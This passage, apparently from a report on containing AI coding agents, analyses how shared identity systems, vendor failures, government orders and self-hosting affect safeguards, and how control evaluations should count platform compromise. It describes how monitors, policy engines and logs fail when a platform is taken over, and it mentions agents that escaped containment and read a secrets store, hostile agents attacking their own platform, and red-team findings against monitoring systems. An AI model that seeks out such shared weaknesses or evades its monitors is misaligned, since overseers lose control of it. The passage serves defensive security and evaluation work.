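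Making every safeguard ten times better barely reduces the chance of joint failure, because nearly all joint failures come from the identity system the safeguards share. Moving one safeguard to a separate identity system, even one no more secure than the first, makes joint failure about 83 times less likely.

This arithmetic simplifies the real risks. An intruder who controls the identity system may have no interest in the company's agent, which makes the danger smaller than the table shows. But a hostile agent has a reason to look for whatever its safeguards share, such as the secrets store at OpenAI. The one-in-1,000 figure is also the hardest for a customer to estimate, because the provider holds most of the evidence about its identity system.

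### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group had stolen a signing key from Microsoft. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token that other services accept as proof of who the person is. Anyone with the key could therefore pose as other users.

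The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the key, combined with another flaw, gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major security incidents, wrote the review.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a large cloud outage, putting continuous service ahead of limiting how long a stolen key would be useful. It had not finished an automatic replacement system, so the old key still worked two years later. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate error let it open business and government accounts.

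The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a log available only with a more expensive licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that the intruders were using tokens it had never issued. By then, the intruders had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

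By the end of the board's review, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key but still did not know how or when it happened. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a probable explanation, that the key had leaked through a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key had been in any such file, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Until then, customers assessing their own risk had reason to think that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

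The board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google recorded many of the tokens it issued, which let it recognise a token it had not issued. AWS tied each signature to a specific request. Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys, so a thief who stole one customer's key would not gain access to the other customers.

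Joyce (2024), a member of the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had since seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. His view is informed, but another serious flaw in Microsoft's identity system became known the following year.

### A flaw that crossed customer boundaries

Entra ID is the identity system that organisations use to control access to Microsoft's cloud services and many other products. Each customer has a separate area called a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old Microsoft interface did not properly check which tenant a credential came from. Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could have become an administrator in almost any tenant. The possible exceptions were the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which he could not test.

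MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Mollema reported it on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft said its internal records showed no abuse.

Customers could not fully check that. Mollema found that an attacker could have read a tenant's user details, security policies and some device encryption keys without leaving any log. Changes usually left a record, but anyone who did not know which odd detail to look for would have taken them for the work of a legitimate administrator. Customers also had no setting that would have protected them. In 2023 the State Department had caught the intruders using a log that Microsoft supplied, but here there was no log of what an attacker read.

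Microsoft told customers in its notice that they did not need to act. SecurityWeek objected that this wording made the flaw sound minor when a hostile state could have used it to do immense harm. The notice was accurate about the repair, but a customer deciding how much to depend on one identity system also needs to know how far the flaw reached.

If the software company had used Entra for its reviewers and administrators, an intruder could have approved the agent's changes under a reviewer's name. The policy engine would have worked correctly but received false information about who was asking.

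Neither case gives a rate that a customer could use in the calculation above. The 2023 intruders could have opened almost any mailbox but chose just over 500 people, so the risk was tiny for an average customer but high for a senior diplomat. Nobody is known to have exploited the 2025 flaw. Still, one large provider had two flaws this far-reaching in about two years, which suggests that customers shouldn't assume the boundary between tenants will always hold.

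### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes, which involved no attacker, led airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone appointments.

CrowdStrike's software monitors for intrusions from inside the Windows kernel, where it has access to almost everything and is hard for malicious programs to switch off. Because it runs in the kernel, a fault in it can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike frequently sent out small files describing new threats. One of these files required the software to read 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the machine. CrowdStrike's checking tool had a bug that let the file through, and the company sent it to all customers at once instead of starting with a small group.

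Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind in case of a bad release. This did not protect them, because the setting applied to new versions of the program but not to the threat files. They had understood that CrowdStrike's program was in their trusted computing base, but probably not that every threat file was too.

The failure was obvious within minutes, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Repair took much longer because staff had to fix many of the crashed machines one at a time. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of Windows machines were affected, which shows that a count of machines can be a poor measure of a supplier's importance. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive the files.

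Such a crash would endanger an agent's containment mainly if it stopped the monitor but left the agent running. A malicious update delivered the same way would be worse, because it could leave every machine running while the security software ignored the intruder.

### When a government withdraws the model

The law can also force a provider to fail its customers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

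Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

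The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to both models resumed on July 1, though Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations. The evidence about how serious the bypass was comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back. Whether the order was justified makes little difference to a customer's planning, since Anthropic had to obey it either way.

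Anthropic's other models stayed available. In the coding-agent example, the monitor is an older model, so if Fable 5 had been the agent, the agent would have stopped and the monitor would have kept working. If a company had instead used Fable 5 as the monitor and an older model as the agent, the agent would have worked without a monitor from that Friday evening unless the company's driving program stopped it automatically.

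Buying the same model through a second cloud would not have helped, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Another American laboratory might not have been a safe alternative either. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Providers in one country share a government, which, like a shared identity system, can be a common cause of failure.

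Anthropic warned that the restored model's new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is sensible for a person writing code, but a monitor often reads material that looks like an attack, so some of its verdicts might now come from a model that the company running the monitor had never tested in that role. That company should record which model produced each verdict and treat an unexpected substitution as a failed check.

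Legal control also affects secrecy. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A provider's own safety measures can increase how much data it holds. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. That data would include any source code in the software company's prompts.

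### The case for large providers

Large providers can afford security work that few of their customers could match. After Chinese hackers attacked Google and other companies in 2009, Google rebuilt much of its identity system, automated key replacement and gave staff stronger login protection. When Mollema reported the Entra flaw, Microsoft fixed it for every customer in three days. If thousands of organisations had run their own copies of the software, many would probably have taken months to fix it, as some sandbox vendors did in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study.

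A large provider also attracts more scrutiny. Independent researchers such as Mollema study it because a flaw there affects many people, and its business customers can demand outside audits. Buying several services that already work together may also avoid some mistakes. In Anthropic's products, the failures were in the custom code around the established software, and a company that joins services from five suppliers has to write more of that code.

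These are good arguments, and for most companies they probably outweigh the risk of a rare provider-wide failure. But they show only that a large provider can be secure. Microsoft had far more money than Oracle, yet the board judged its protection against this kind of theft to be weaker. The board concluded that Microsoft's culture had given security too low a priority.

A provider's size also matters less than what its customers share. If all customers depend on one signing key, that key is a single point of failure. Giving each customer a separate key limits the damage from a stolen key to one customer, even at a provider with a quarter of the market. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended separate keys where possible, frequent automatic key replacement, and a record of every token issued. It noted that at least one major provider already used each of its recommended practices. A customer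 comparing clouds would learn more from asking about these practices than from market shares.

### What regulators inspect

Customers have little power to make a provider answer such questions. Financial regulators have more, and they have begun to supervise technology suppliers directly because many banks depend on the same ones.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets European financial authorities designate a supplier as critical and appoint a lead overseer, who can demand documents, visit premises and recommend changes. The overseer reviews areas such as physical security, risk management, incident reporting, testing and audits. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It did not include CrowdStrike or any specialist AI laboratory.

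A provider that refuses to supply information or allow an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, but it does not face them for rejecting a recommendation. If its explanation for the rejection is inadequate, the overseer can publicise that, and national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. The threat of such an order is weakest against the largest providers. If many banks depend on one cloud and would need years to move, ordering them to leave could cause the disruption the regulator was trying to prevent.

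The UK's rules took effect in the same month. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. Designated suppliers must report serious incidents, assess themselves each year and test whether they could keep important services running through a disruption. The regulators can commission an expert review and restrict what a supplier sells to financial firms.

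Inspectors with these powers could have caught some of the failures above. Asking Microsoft for the age of every active signing key would have turned up one from 2016, and asking CrowdStrike how it released threat files would have revealed that it did so all at once. The Entra flaw would have been much harder to find this way, because it lay in undocumented credentials and a missing check in an old interface. Mollema found it by testing, not by reviewing procedures.

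Both regimes focus mainly on whether financial services can keep operating, so they don't address the main questions about containing an agent. They don't routinely establish that a hypervisor is running the code its engineers reviewed, which attestation is meant to establish. They don't measure how often a monitor misses a harmful action, and their oversight of the supplier doesn't cover the customer's own permissions and network rules. The software company in the example isn't a financial firm, so it benefits only when a provider makes an improvement for all its customers.

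In the United States, the review board wanted CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to check each year which identity protections the major providers used and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It also wanted the government to be able to conduct special reviews of approved cloud services after a serious incident. The published results would be especially useful to companies outside finance, which could compare providers without investigating each one. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

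## Self-hosting compared with hosted platforms

A company that worries about its providers can run more of its deployment itself. The software company in the coding-agent example already operates its own policy engine and sandbox, but on rented machines. Suppose it moves everything onto servers in its own building, starting with the policy engine and logs, then the runtime, the monitor, and finally the agent's model.

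| What moves in-house | Who leaves the trusted computing base | Who stays | Who arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine and log store | The cloud provider, as keeper of the rules and of old log entries | The cloud provider, for the sandbox; the model provider; chip and firmware makers; open source maintainers | Local administrators, whoever patches the servers and whoever can enter the server room |
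| Runtime, with its network rules and package mirror | The cloud provider's hypervisor, management plane and staff | The model provider; chip and firmware makers; open source maintainers | Staff who maintain the isolation layer and the network |
| Monitor | The model provider, as judge of the agent's actions | The model provider, for the agent; chip and firmware makers; open source maintainers | The developer of the monitor's weights, and the makers of its GPUs and their drivers |
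| Agent's model | The model provider | Chip and firmware makers; open source maintainers | The developer of the agent's weights, and staff who can run a large GPU cluster |

A company has to trust chip makers, firmware writers and open source maintainers whether it self-hosts or uses a hosted platform. The malicious LiteLLM releases, for example, would have stolen credentials from a company's own server just as they did from a rented one.

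### What each move achieves

Moving only the policy engine achieves less than the table suggests. The driving program is still on a rented machine, and someone who controls the hypervisor there could alter it to ignore the engine's refusals, so the company has to move some credentials as well. A gateway next to the policy engine could hold the only key that lets an agent change the code repository, and make approved changes itself. An intruder in the cloud would then have to request changes through the gateway. The engine still couldn't control what happens inside the cloud sandbox.

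The in-house log has a similar limitation, since a compromised driving program could send it false entries. But nobody at the cloud provider could alter entries the log had already received.

Both benefits disappear if administrators sign in to the in-house servers through the cloud provider's identity system. This is easy to overlook, because many companies use one login for everything.

Moving the runtime in-house removes the provider's hypervisor and management plane, which the company had no way to inspect, from what the company has to trust. But the company itself then has to patch the isolation layer. Some of the sandbox vendors that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied took more than a year to adopt a fixed version, and a small company with other priorities could easily be as slow. An escape also becomes more dangerous in one respect, because the agent may reach the company's payroll system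 instead of a cloud provider's host, unless the company gives its agents a separate network.

The package mirror that failed at OpenAI was self-hosted, and OpenAI has far more engineers than most companies. A company that copied the design onto its own servers would have the same problem.

No provider can replace or withdraw the model in a self-hosted monitor, which is a clear advantage. But if the monitor runs on a single server and that server breaks, the agent has to stop until somebody repairs the server.

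Self-hosting the agent's model mostly helps with secrecy, because prompts containing source code no longer leave the company. It does much less to block harmful actions if the policy engine and monitor are already designed for an untrusted model. It also removes a safeguard the company may have overlooked, since model providers watch for misuse and can cut off an account.

### Closed models on the customer's premises

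The developers of most leading models keep the weights secret, so customers can normally reach those models only through a provider. Some vendors now install closed models in the customer's building but continue to manage the machines.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes private Gemini models on dedicated, Google-managed hardware connected to the customer's local network. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* presents not having to manage this hardware as an advantage for customers. An air-gapped version, with no connection to outside networks, is also available. Google Cloud describes both versions as fully managed. It also offers Gemini on Nvidia's Blackwell systems with confidential computing.

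AWS and Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for Claude on December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026). It uses AWS AI Factories. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, explains that the customer supplies space, power and cooling, while AWS installs and operates the chips, network and storage. Only that customer, or a group it chooses, uses the installation. Amazon says this is the first time Claude models have been available on-premises. Cornelißen points out that the customer still depends on both AWS and Anthropic.

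These products keep data in the building and other customers off the machines, but the vendor's software and usually the vendor's administrators remain in the trusted computing base. The most useful gain for containment may be that the customer can unplug a machine that no longer responds to software commands, which only the provider can do in a public cloud.

Self-hosting also gives the customer physical access to the hardware, so the customer could try to steal the vendor's model with the kind of attack that defeated Intel's and AMD's protections in 2025. This is presumably one reason vendors want to keep managing the machines. If a government ordered a model withdrawn, as happened with Fable 5 in June, the vendor could probably still disable it on connected hardware, because the vendor operates the machines.

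### How far behind open-weight models are

A company that wants no model provider needs an open-weight model, which will be somewhat weaker than the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

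The gap looks larger on some tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so the private figure may be more accurate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber skills at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

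An agent running on a weaker model completes fewer tasks. The gap matters less for the monitor, because AI control researchers often choose an older, less capable model for that role anyway. The cyber figure is probably the most relevant one for a monitor, since a monitor that has less knowledge of attacks than the agent is likely to miss some of them.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The leading open-weight models are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

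Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' findings on three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. The food delivery company DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from Moonshot AI. The model's origin became public only when an independent developer recognised it. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year.

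The Cursor case is the most worrying for containment because a company could buy what it thought was an American model and end up with a Chinese developer in its trusted computing base. The committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Ordinary testing could easily miss a fault like that in a coding agent or a monitor.

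The future supply of open-weight models is also uncertain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which Chinese developers could release basic models freely, would face a security review for the most advanced ones, and would keep the most sensitive for domestic use. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a security expert at a Washington think tank, who expects companies to ignore such risks to save money.

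But the comparison with Huawei is weak in several ways. A telecoms company needs the manufacturer's updates and spare parts, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Beijing could withhold the next model but could not take back those companies already have. Customers did lose access to a leading model in June, but because of an American order.

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that user data is much less likely to reach China when a company runs Chinese models on American servers. DoorDash told them it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most other uses almost immediately.

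*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which is hardly neutral, quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it would raise American companies' costs. War on the Rocks makes a better version of the cost argument, that compliance rules can push developers toward less regulated options, potentially including services hosted in China with no screening.

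For a company that runs the weights itself, the concern about data seems minor and the concern about dependence moderate. Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern, but it applies to every open-weight model, because nobody can detect a backdoor by inspecting the weights. A developer's nationality mainly affects whether it might have a motive to plant one. A company could reasonably choose Ergo over Kimi as its monitor, even though Ergo is about three months behind in capability. Amazon released Ergo's weights 11 days after the committees complained that the United States lacked a competitive alternative.

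### What internet scans have found

Ollama is an open source program that lets people run models on their own hardware. By default it answers requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a search for servers exposed this way, done with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.

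About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. A stranger who can send requests to such a server may be able to direct an agent inside someone else's network. SentinelLABS considers this the most severe risk it found, especially since many of the always-online servers don't require authentication.

The total overstates the problem at any one time, because 36% of the hosts appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced roughly three-quarters of the observations.

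The scans can't show what share of self-hosted models are badly run. They can't detect a server behind a firewall, so nobody knows how many well-run ones there are. Home internet addresses change, so one computer may be counted as several hosts. A server that advertises tool calling may have no tools connected.

More than half of the hosts were on telecoms networks, which include home internet connections, so many probably belong to hobbyists. But about a third were on large cloud companies' networks, and some of those are presumably business systems. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. The scans are good evidence that one wrong setting can undo a self-hosted system's protection and that the owner may not notice, but they are little help in estimating how often professional teams make that mistake.

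SentinelLABS also found that nearly half the hosts used the same compressed file format, and that the same three model families ranked highest by every measure. A flaw in that format could therefore cause a common-mode failure, affecting servers in thousands of networks at once even though their owners share no cloud provider.

### Costs, skills and RAND's security levels

Running a leading open-weight model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current leader, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which is most of the memory of eight 192-gigabyte GPUs, and processing prompts needs additional memory. The most common models in the Ollama scans were at least 200 times smaller, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Compression can change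 how a model behaves, so a company should measure a monitor's error rates on the exact version it will run.

Saving money is a poor reason to self-host. Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared prices in July and found that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. These prices were for hosted access, so a company can get the savings without buying servers.

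Skills are probably a bigger obstacle than hardware. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency and its allies, covers organisations that run other developers' AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It advises them to:

- apply patches from chip makers as well as software vendors
- keep encryption keys in a dedicated hardware module
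- require two people for access to model weights
- store logs where nobody can change them
- hire outside experts to try to break in
- be able to cut off all incoming connections during a major incident

Someone also has to be on duty at all hours to do the last of these. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even without holidays or illness. At OpenAI, agents were reading a secrets store within three hours of an alert.

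RAND (2024), in a study by the American research organisation of how to protect model weights, offers a way to judge whether such an effort is good enough. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
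| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND wrote for AI developers who need to keep their model weights secret, and it sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that anyone can download. A self-hosted monitor with public weights therefore doesn't need protection from theft, but it does need protection from someone replacing it with a version that approves everything. That is an integrity problem, which is outside RAND's scope, though RAND's security levels are still useful for ranking attackers by capability.

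A competent small company could probably reach level 2. Level 3 is much harder because the company must guard against its own administrators, and it may have only two or three. Large cloud providers should do better, but even they can fall short of level 4, as Microsoft did when Chinese hackers stole its signing key. Self-hosting therefore makes the most sense for a company that fears getting caught up in an attack on its provider, and the least for one that a capable government wants to attack directly. The scale also applies to hostile agents, and a platform built to level 2 would probably not have contained the agents that escaped at OpenAI.

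### Mixed arrangements

If the software company moved everything in-house, one of its administrators might be able to rewrite the policy, replace the monitor and delete the log. The safeguards would still share a dependency, as they did on the cloud provider's identity system, but fewer specialists would be watching it. Dividing the safeguards between organisations can make them more independent than moving them all to one place.

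| Arrangement | Independence gained | What the safeguards still share |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent; self-hosted gateway, policy engine and log | An intruder at the cloud provider can't approve repository changes or rewrite old log entries | The company's administrators |
| Agent and monitor from two laboratories, on one cloud | The models are less likely to make the same mistakes | The cloud's identity system and management plane |
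| Agent and monitor from two laboratories, on two clouds | An intruder at one cloud can't control both models | The driving program, which has to obey the monitor; often one government |
| Hosted agent; self-hosted open-weight monitor | No provider can replace or withdraw the monitor | The driving program, and perhaps some training data |
| Everything self-hosted | No cloud or model provider can disable a safeguard | The company's administrators, building and network |

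Keeping two laboratories' models on separate platforms takes deliberate effort, because it is increasingly convenient to buy both from the same cloud. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that AWS will offer both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in customers' own data centres, through the same Bedrock service. On Google Cloud, Claude is already generally available and OpenAI's models are in private preview, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

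An open-weight monitor may also not be fully independent of a closed agent, even when they come from different developers. The House committees cite an assessment by US agencies that six leading Chinese developers had trained models on large quantities of output from American models. A monitor trained on output from the agent's model family might share some of the agent's blind spots. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects monitoring, so a company should test the particular pair it plans to use.

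For the software company, the gateway, policy engine and log are the best components to self-host first. They run on an ordinary server without GPUs, and they protect the repository even if the cloud provider fails. Their administrators should not share accounts with the people who run the agent, and no single person should be able to change both the policy and the log. A self-hosted monitor is worth adding if the company can staff it. Self-hosting the agent's model makes sense mainly for a company whose source code must stay on its premises.

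## How control evaluations should treat compromise of the platform

In a control evaluation, a red team usually writes attacks for an agent to carry out, and researchers count how many get past the safeguards. These attacks normally don't target the platform. CSET describes a typical protocol from *Ctrl-Z*, a Redwood Research paper, in which a monitor reads each action. If an action looks suspicious, the system can ask the agent for another version and run a harmless one, give the step to an older model that researchers trust, or pass the case to a person. All of these responses rely on the platform, because the driving program has to run the replacement instead of the original and the alert has to reach somebody. If an intruder controls the driving program, the monitor's measured error rate is not much use.

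### Adding the platform to the risk estimate

Let C be the event that someone controls enough of the platform to weaken the safeguards. That could be an outside attacker, an insider or the agent itself. The overall risk is then:

P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm given C) + P(not C) × P(harm given not C)

A control evaluation normally estimates only P(harm given not C). Suppose that a hostile agent makes one determined attempt to cause harm, and that it succeeds 1% of the time on a sound platform. Suppose also that P(C) is 0.5% and that half of all attempts succeed once the platform is lost. These values are invented, but they show how the two parts combine:

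0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.0025 + 0.00995 ≈ 1.25%

Platform compromise accounts for a fifth of this risk. If the company makes its safeguards ten times better, the total falls to 0.0025 + 0.000995, or about 0.35%. That is only a 3.6-fold reduction, and about 72% of the remaining risk comes from the platform. Another tenfold improvement in the safeguards would lower the total to 0.26%, while halving P(C) instead would lower it to 0.22%.

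At the start, though, the company was right to work on its safeguards, because even a perfect platform would only have reduced the original 1.25% to 1%. The platform matters more as the safeguards improve, so the laboratories with the best monitors have the most reason to include it in their evaluations.

All three probabilities have to use the same unit, which here is a single attempt. Security teams tend to count break-ins per year, so someone has to convert their figures into a probability per attempt. One break-in every ten years, lasting 18 days, would mean that an intruder controls the platform about 0.5% of the time. Detecting intruders twice as fast would halve that figure.

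But a rate based on ordinary break-ins leaves out attacks by the agent itself. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents among the parties that might tamper with AI systems, alongside states, insiders and terrorist groups. A control evaluation assumes that the agent is hostile, and a hostile agent may attack the platform as part of its attempt. P(C) should therefore be higher in a control evaluation than the rate in a cloud provider's own records.

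C also covers losses of different severity. An intruder who can only delete log entries can hide activity from the monitor but leaves the policy engine working, whereas one who controls the identity system may defeat every safeguard at once (a common-mode failure). Suppose the 0.5% consists of a 0.3% chance of losing only the log store, after which 20% of attempts succeed, and a 0.2% chance of losing the identity system, after which 95% succeed. The platform's contribution is still 0.06% + 0.19% = 0.25%, but about three-quarters of it now comes from losing the identity system, so a company with these numbers should fix that system first.

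### Four ways to treat the platform

| Treatment | What it shows | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State soundness as an assumption | How well the safeguards work on a sound platform | Almost nothing | All platform compromise |
| Put the platform within the red team's scope | Whether testers can find a way to take it over, and whether staff notice | Skilled testers, access to secrets, providers' permission | Flaws the testers don't find, and anything they may not attack |
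| Assess it separately and join the results in a safety case | Whether all the evidence together supports a claim about total risk | Two assessments, and someone to reconcile them | Failures that each team assumes the other has covered |
| Assume it is lost and test the response | How quickly people detect the loss, stop the agent and recover | Downtime and staff time | How likely the loss is, and harm that happens before anyone can respond |

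Stating the assumption that the platform is secure is enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two monitors is better. If both monitors are equally useless on a compromised platform, the possibility of compromise doesn't change which one is better. Deciding whether to deploy an agent requires more, because the result holds only if the assumption does, like the guarantees that agent designs offer, and people who quote it tend to leave out that condition. An evaluator who makes the assumption should at least name the components it covers, because readers can't check a claim as vague as "we assume a secure environment".

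Red teams have begun to attack parts of the platform. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported that the exercise had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had already patched. METR thought that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities.

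Two exercises are a small sample, but testers found flaws within weeks in both, so it is hard to assume that such systems are sound. The exercises show that P(C) is not negligible, but they did not produce a value for it. CSET notes that current control evaluations rely on human-level red teaming, so it may be difficult to tell when agents have become too capable for a protocol, and the same problem applies to the platform.

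Testers need permission to attack a system, so a customer can't try to break into a hypervisor it shares with other customers. Most companies also couldn't hire testers as skilled as a hostile state's hackers. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which teams from its intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure. That would help with the skill problem, but the companies would have to give a government access to some of their most sensitive systems.

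A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. CSET suggests that AI companies could use one to argue that their control protocols make an unacceptable outcome sufficiently unlikely. For the coding agent, the top claim might be that a determined attempt to put a harmful change into the product has less than a 1.5% chance of success. Separate claims would support it, covering the safeguards on an uncompromised platform, the chance that the platform is compromised, and the harm that would follow. Control researchers would supply the evidence for the first, and security engineers would supply the evidence for the other two from attestation reports, audits, proofs and incident records.

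This division of work makes sense because few people have both kinds of expertise, but it also creates the treatment's main weakness, which is that nobody may consider a hostile agent attacking the platform. The security engineers may assess the platform as if the agent were an ordinary program, while the control researchers assume that the platform is sound. OpenAI's package mirror is an example of this kind of gap. Whoever combines the two assessments should look for any assumption that one team made and the other never tested.

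A good safety case also has to cover the organisation. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Its examples are whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour, neither of which can be learned by testing the finished model.

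The fourth treatment assumes that the platform is already compromised. A test team switches off the monitor or alters the log without warning the staff on duty, then measures how long they take to notice, stop the agent and restore a clean system. With the improved safeguards above, cutting P(harm given C) from 50% to 25% would reduce total risk from 0.35% to 0.22%, the same benefit as halving P(C). A company can achieve much of this cut without its provider's help, but it would need that help to halve P(C).

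The drill is useful only if the shutdown doesn't rely on whatever the team is pretending to have lost. In the coding example, the agent's model runs at a separate provider, so the company could stop the agent by cancelling its access to the model even if an intruder controlled the cloud account. CSET mentions hardware that automatically limits how long an agent's code may run, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The company would also need copies of its software and settings that the intruder could not have reached, or it might restore the compromised version.

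Some losses would be too large for one company to handle. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, recommends that developers and governments together prepare emergency procedures for threats that get past the developers' normal oversight. The proposal is aimed at highly advanced systems. A company with one coding agent needs to know whom to call at its cloud provider, but it doesn't need anything so elaborate.

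The best combination for a deployment decision is probably a safety case that uses red-team results and drills as evidence. A small company that can't afford this should write down its assumptions precisely and run drills. Drills cost less than the other ways of testing the platform, and they are the only one of the four treatments that directly measures whether the people involved would act.

### Objections

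**Nobody knows the probability of compromise.** This is true, and multiplying guesses can make an estimate look more precise than it is. But an evaluator who leaves out the term has in effect set P(C) to zero, which is the one value that the record of the past few years rules out. It is better to calculate the result for a range of values:

| P(C) | Total risk if safeguards fail 1% of the time | Total risk if they fail 0.1% of the time |
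|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.02% | 0.12% |
| 0.5% | 1.25% | 0.35% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 2.60% |

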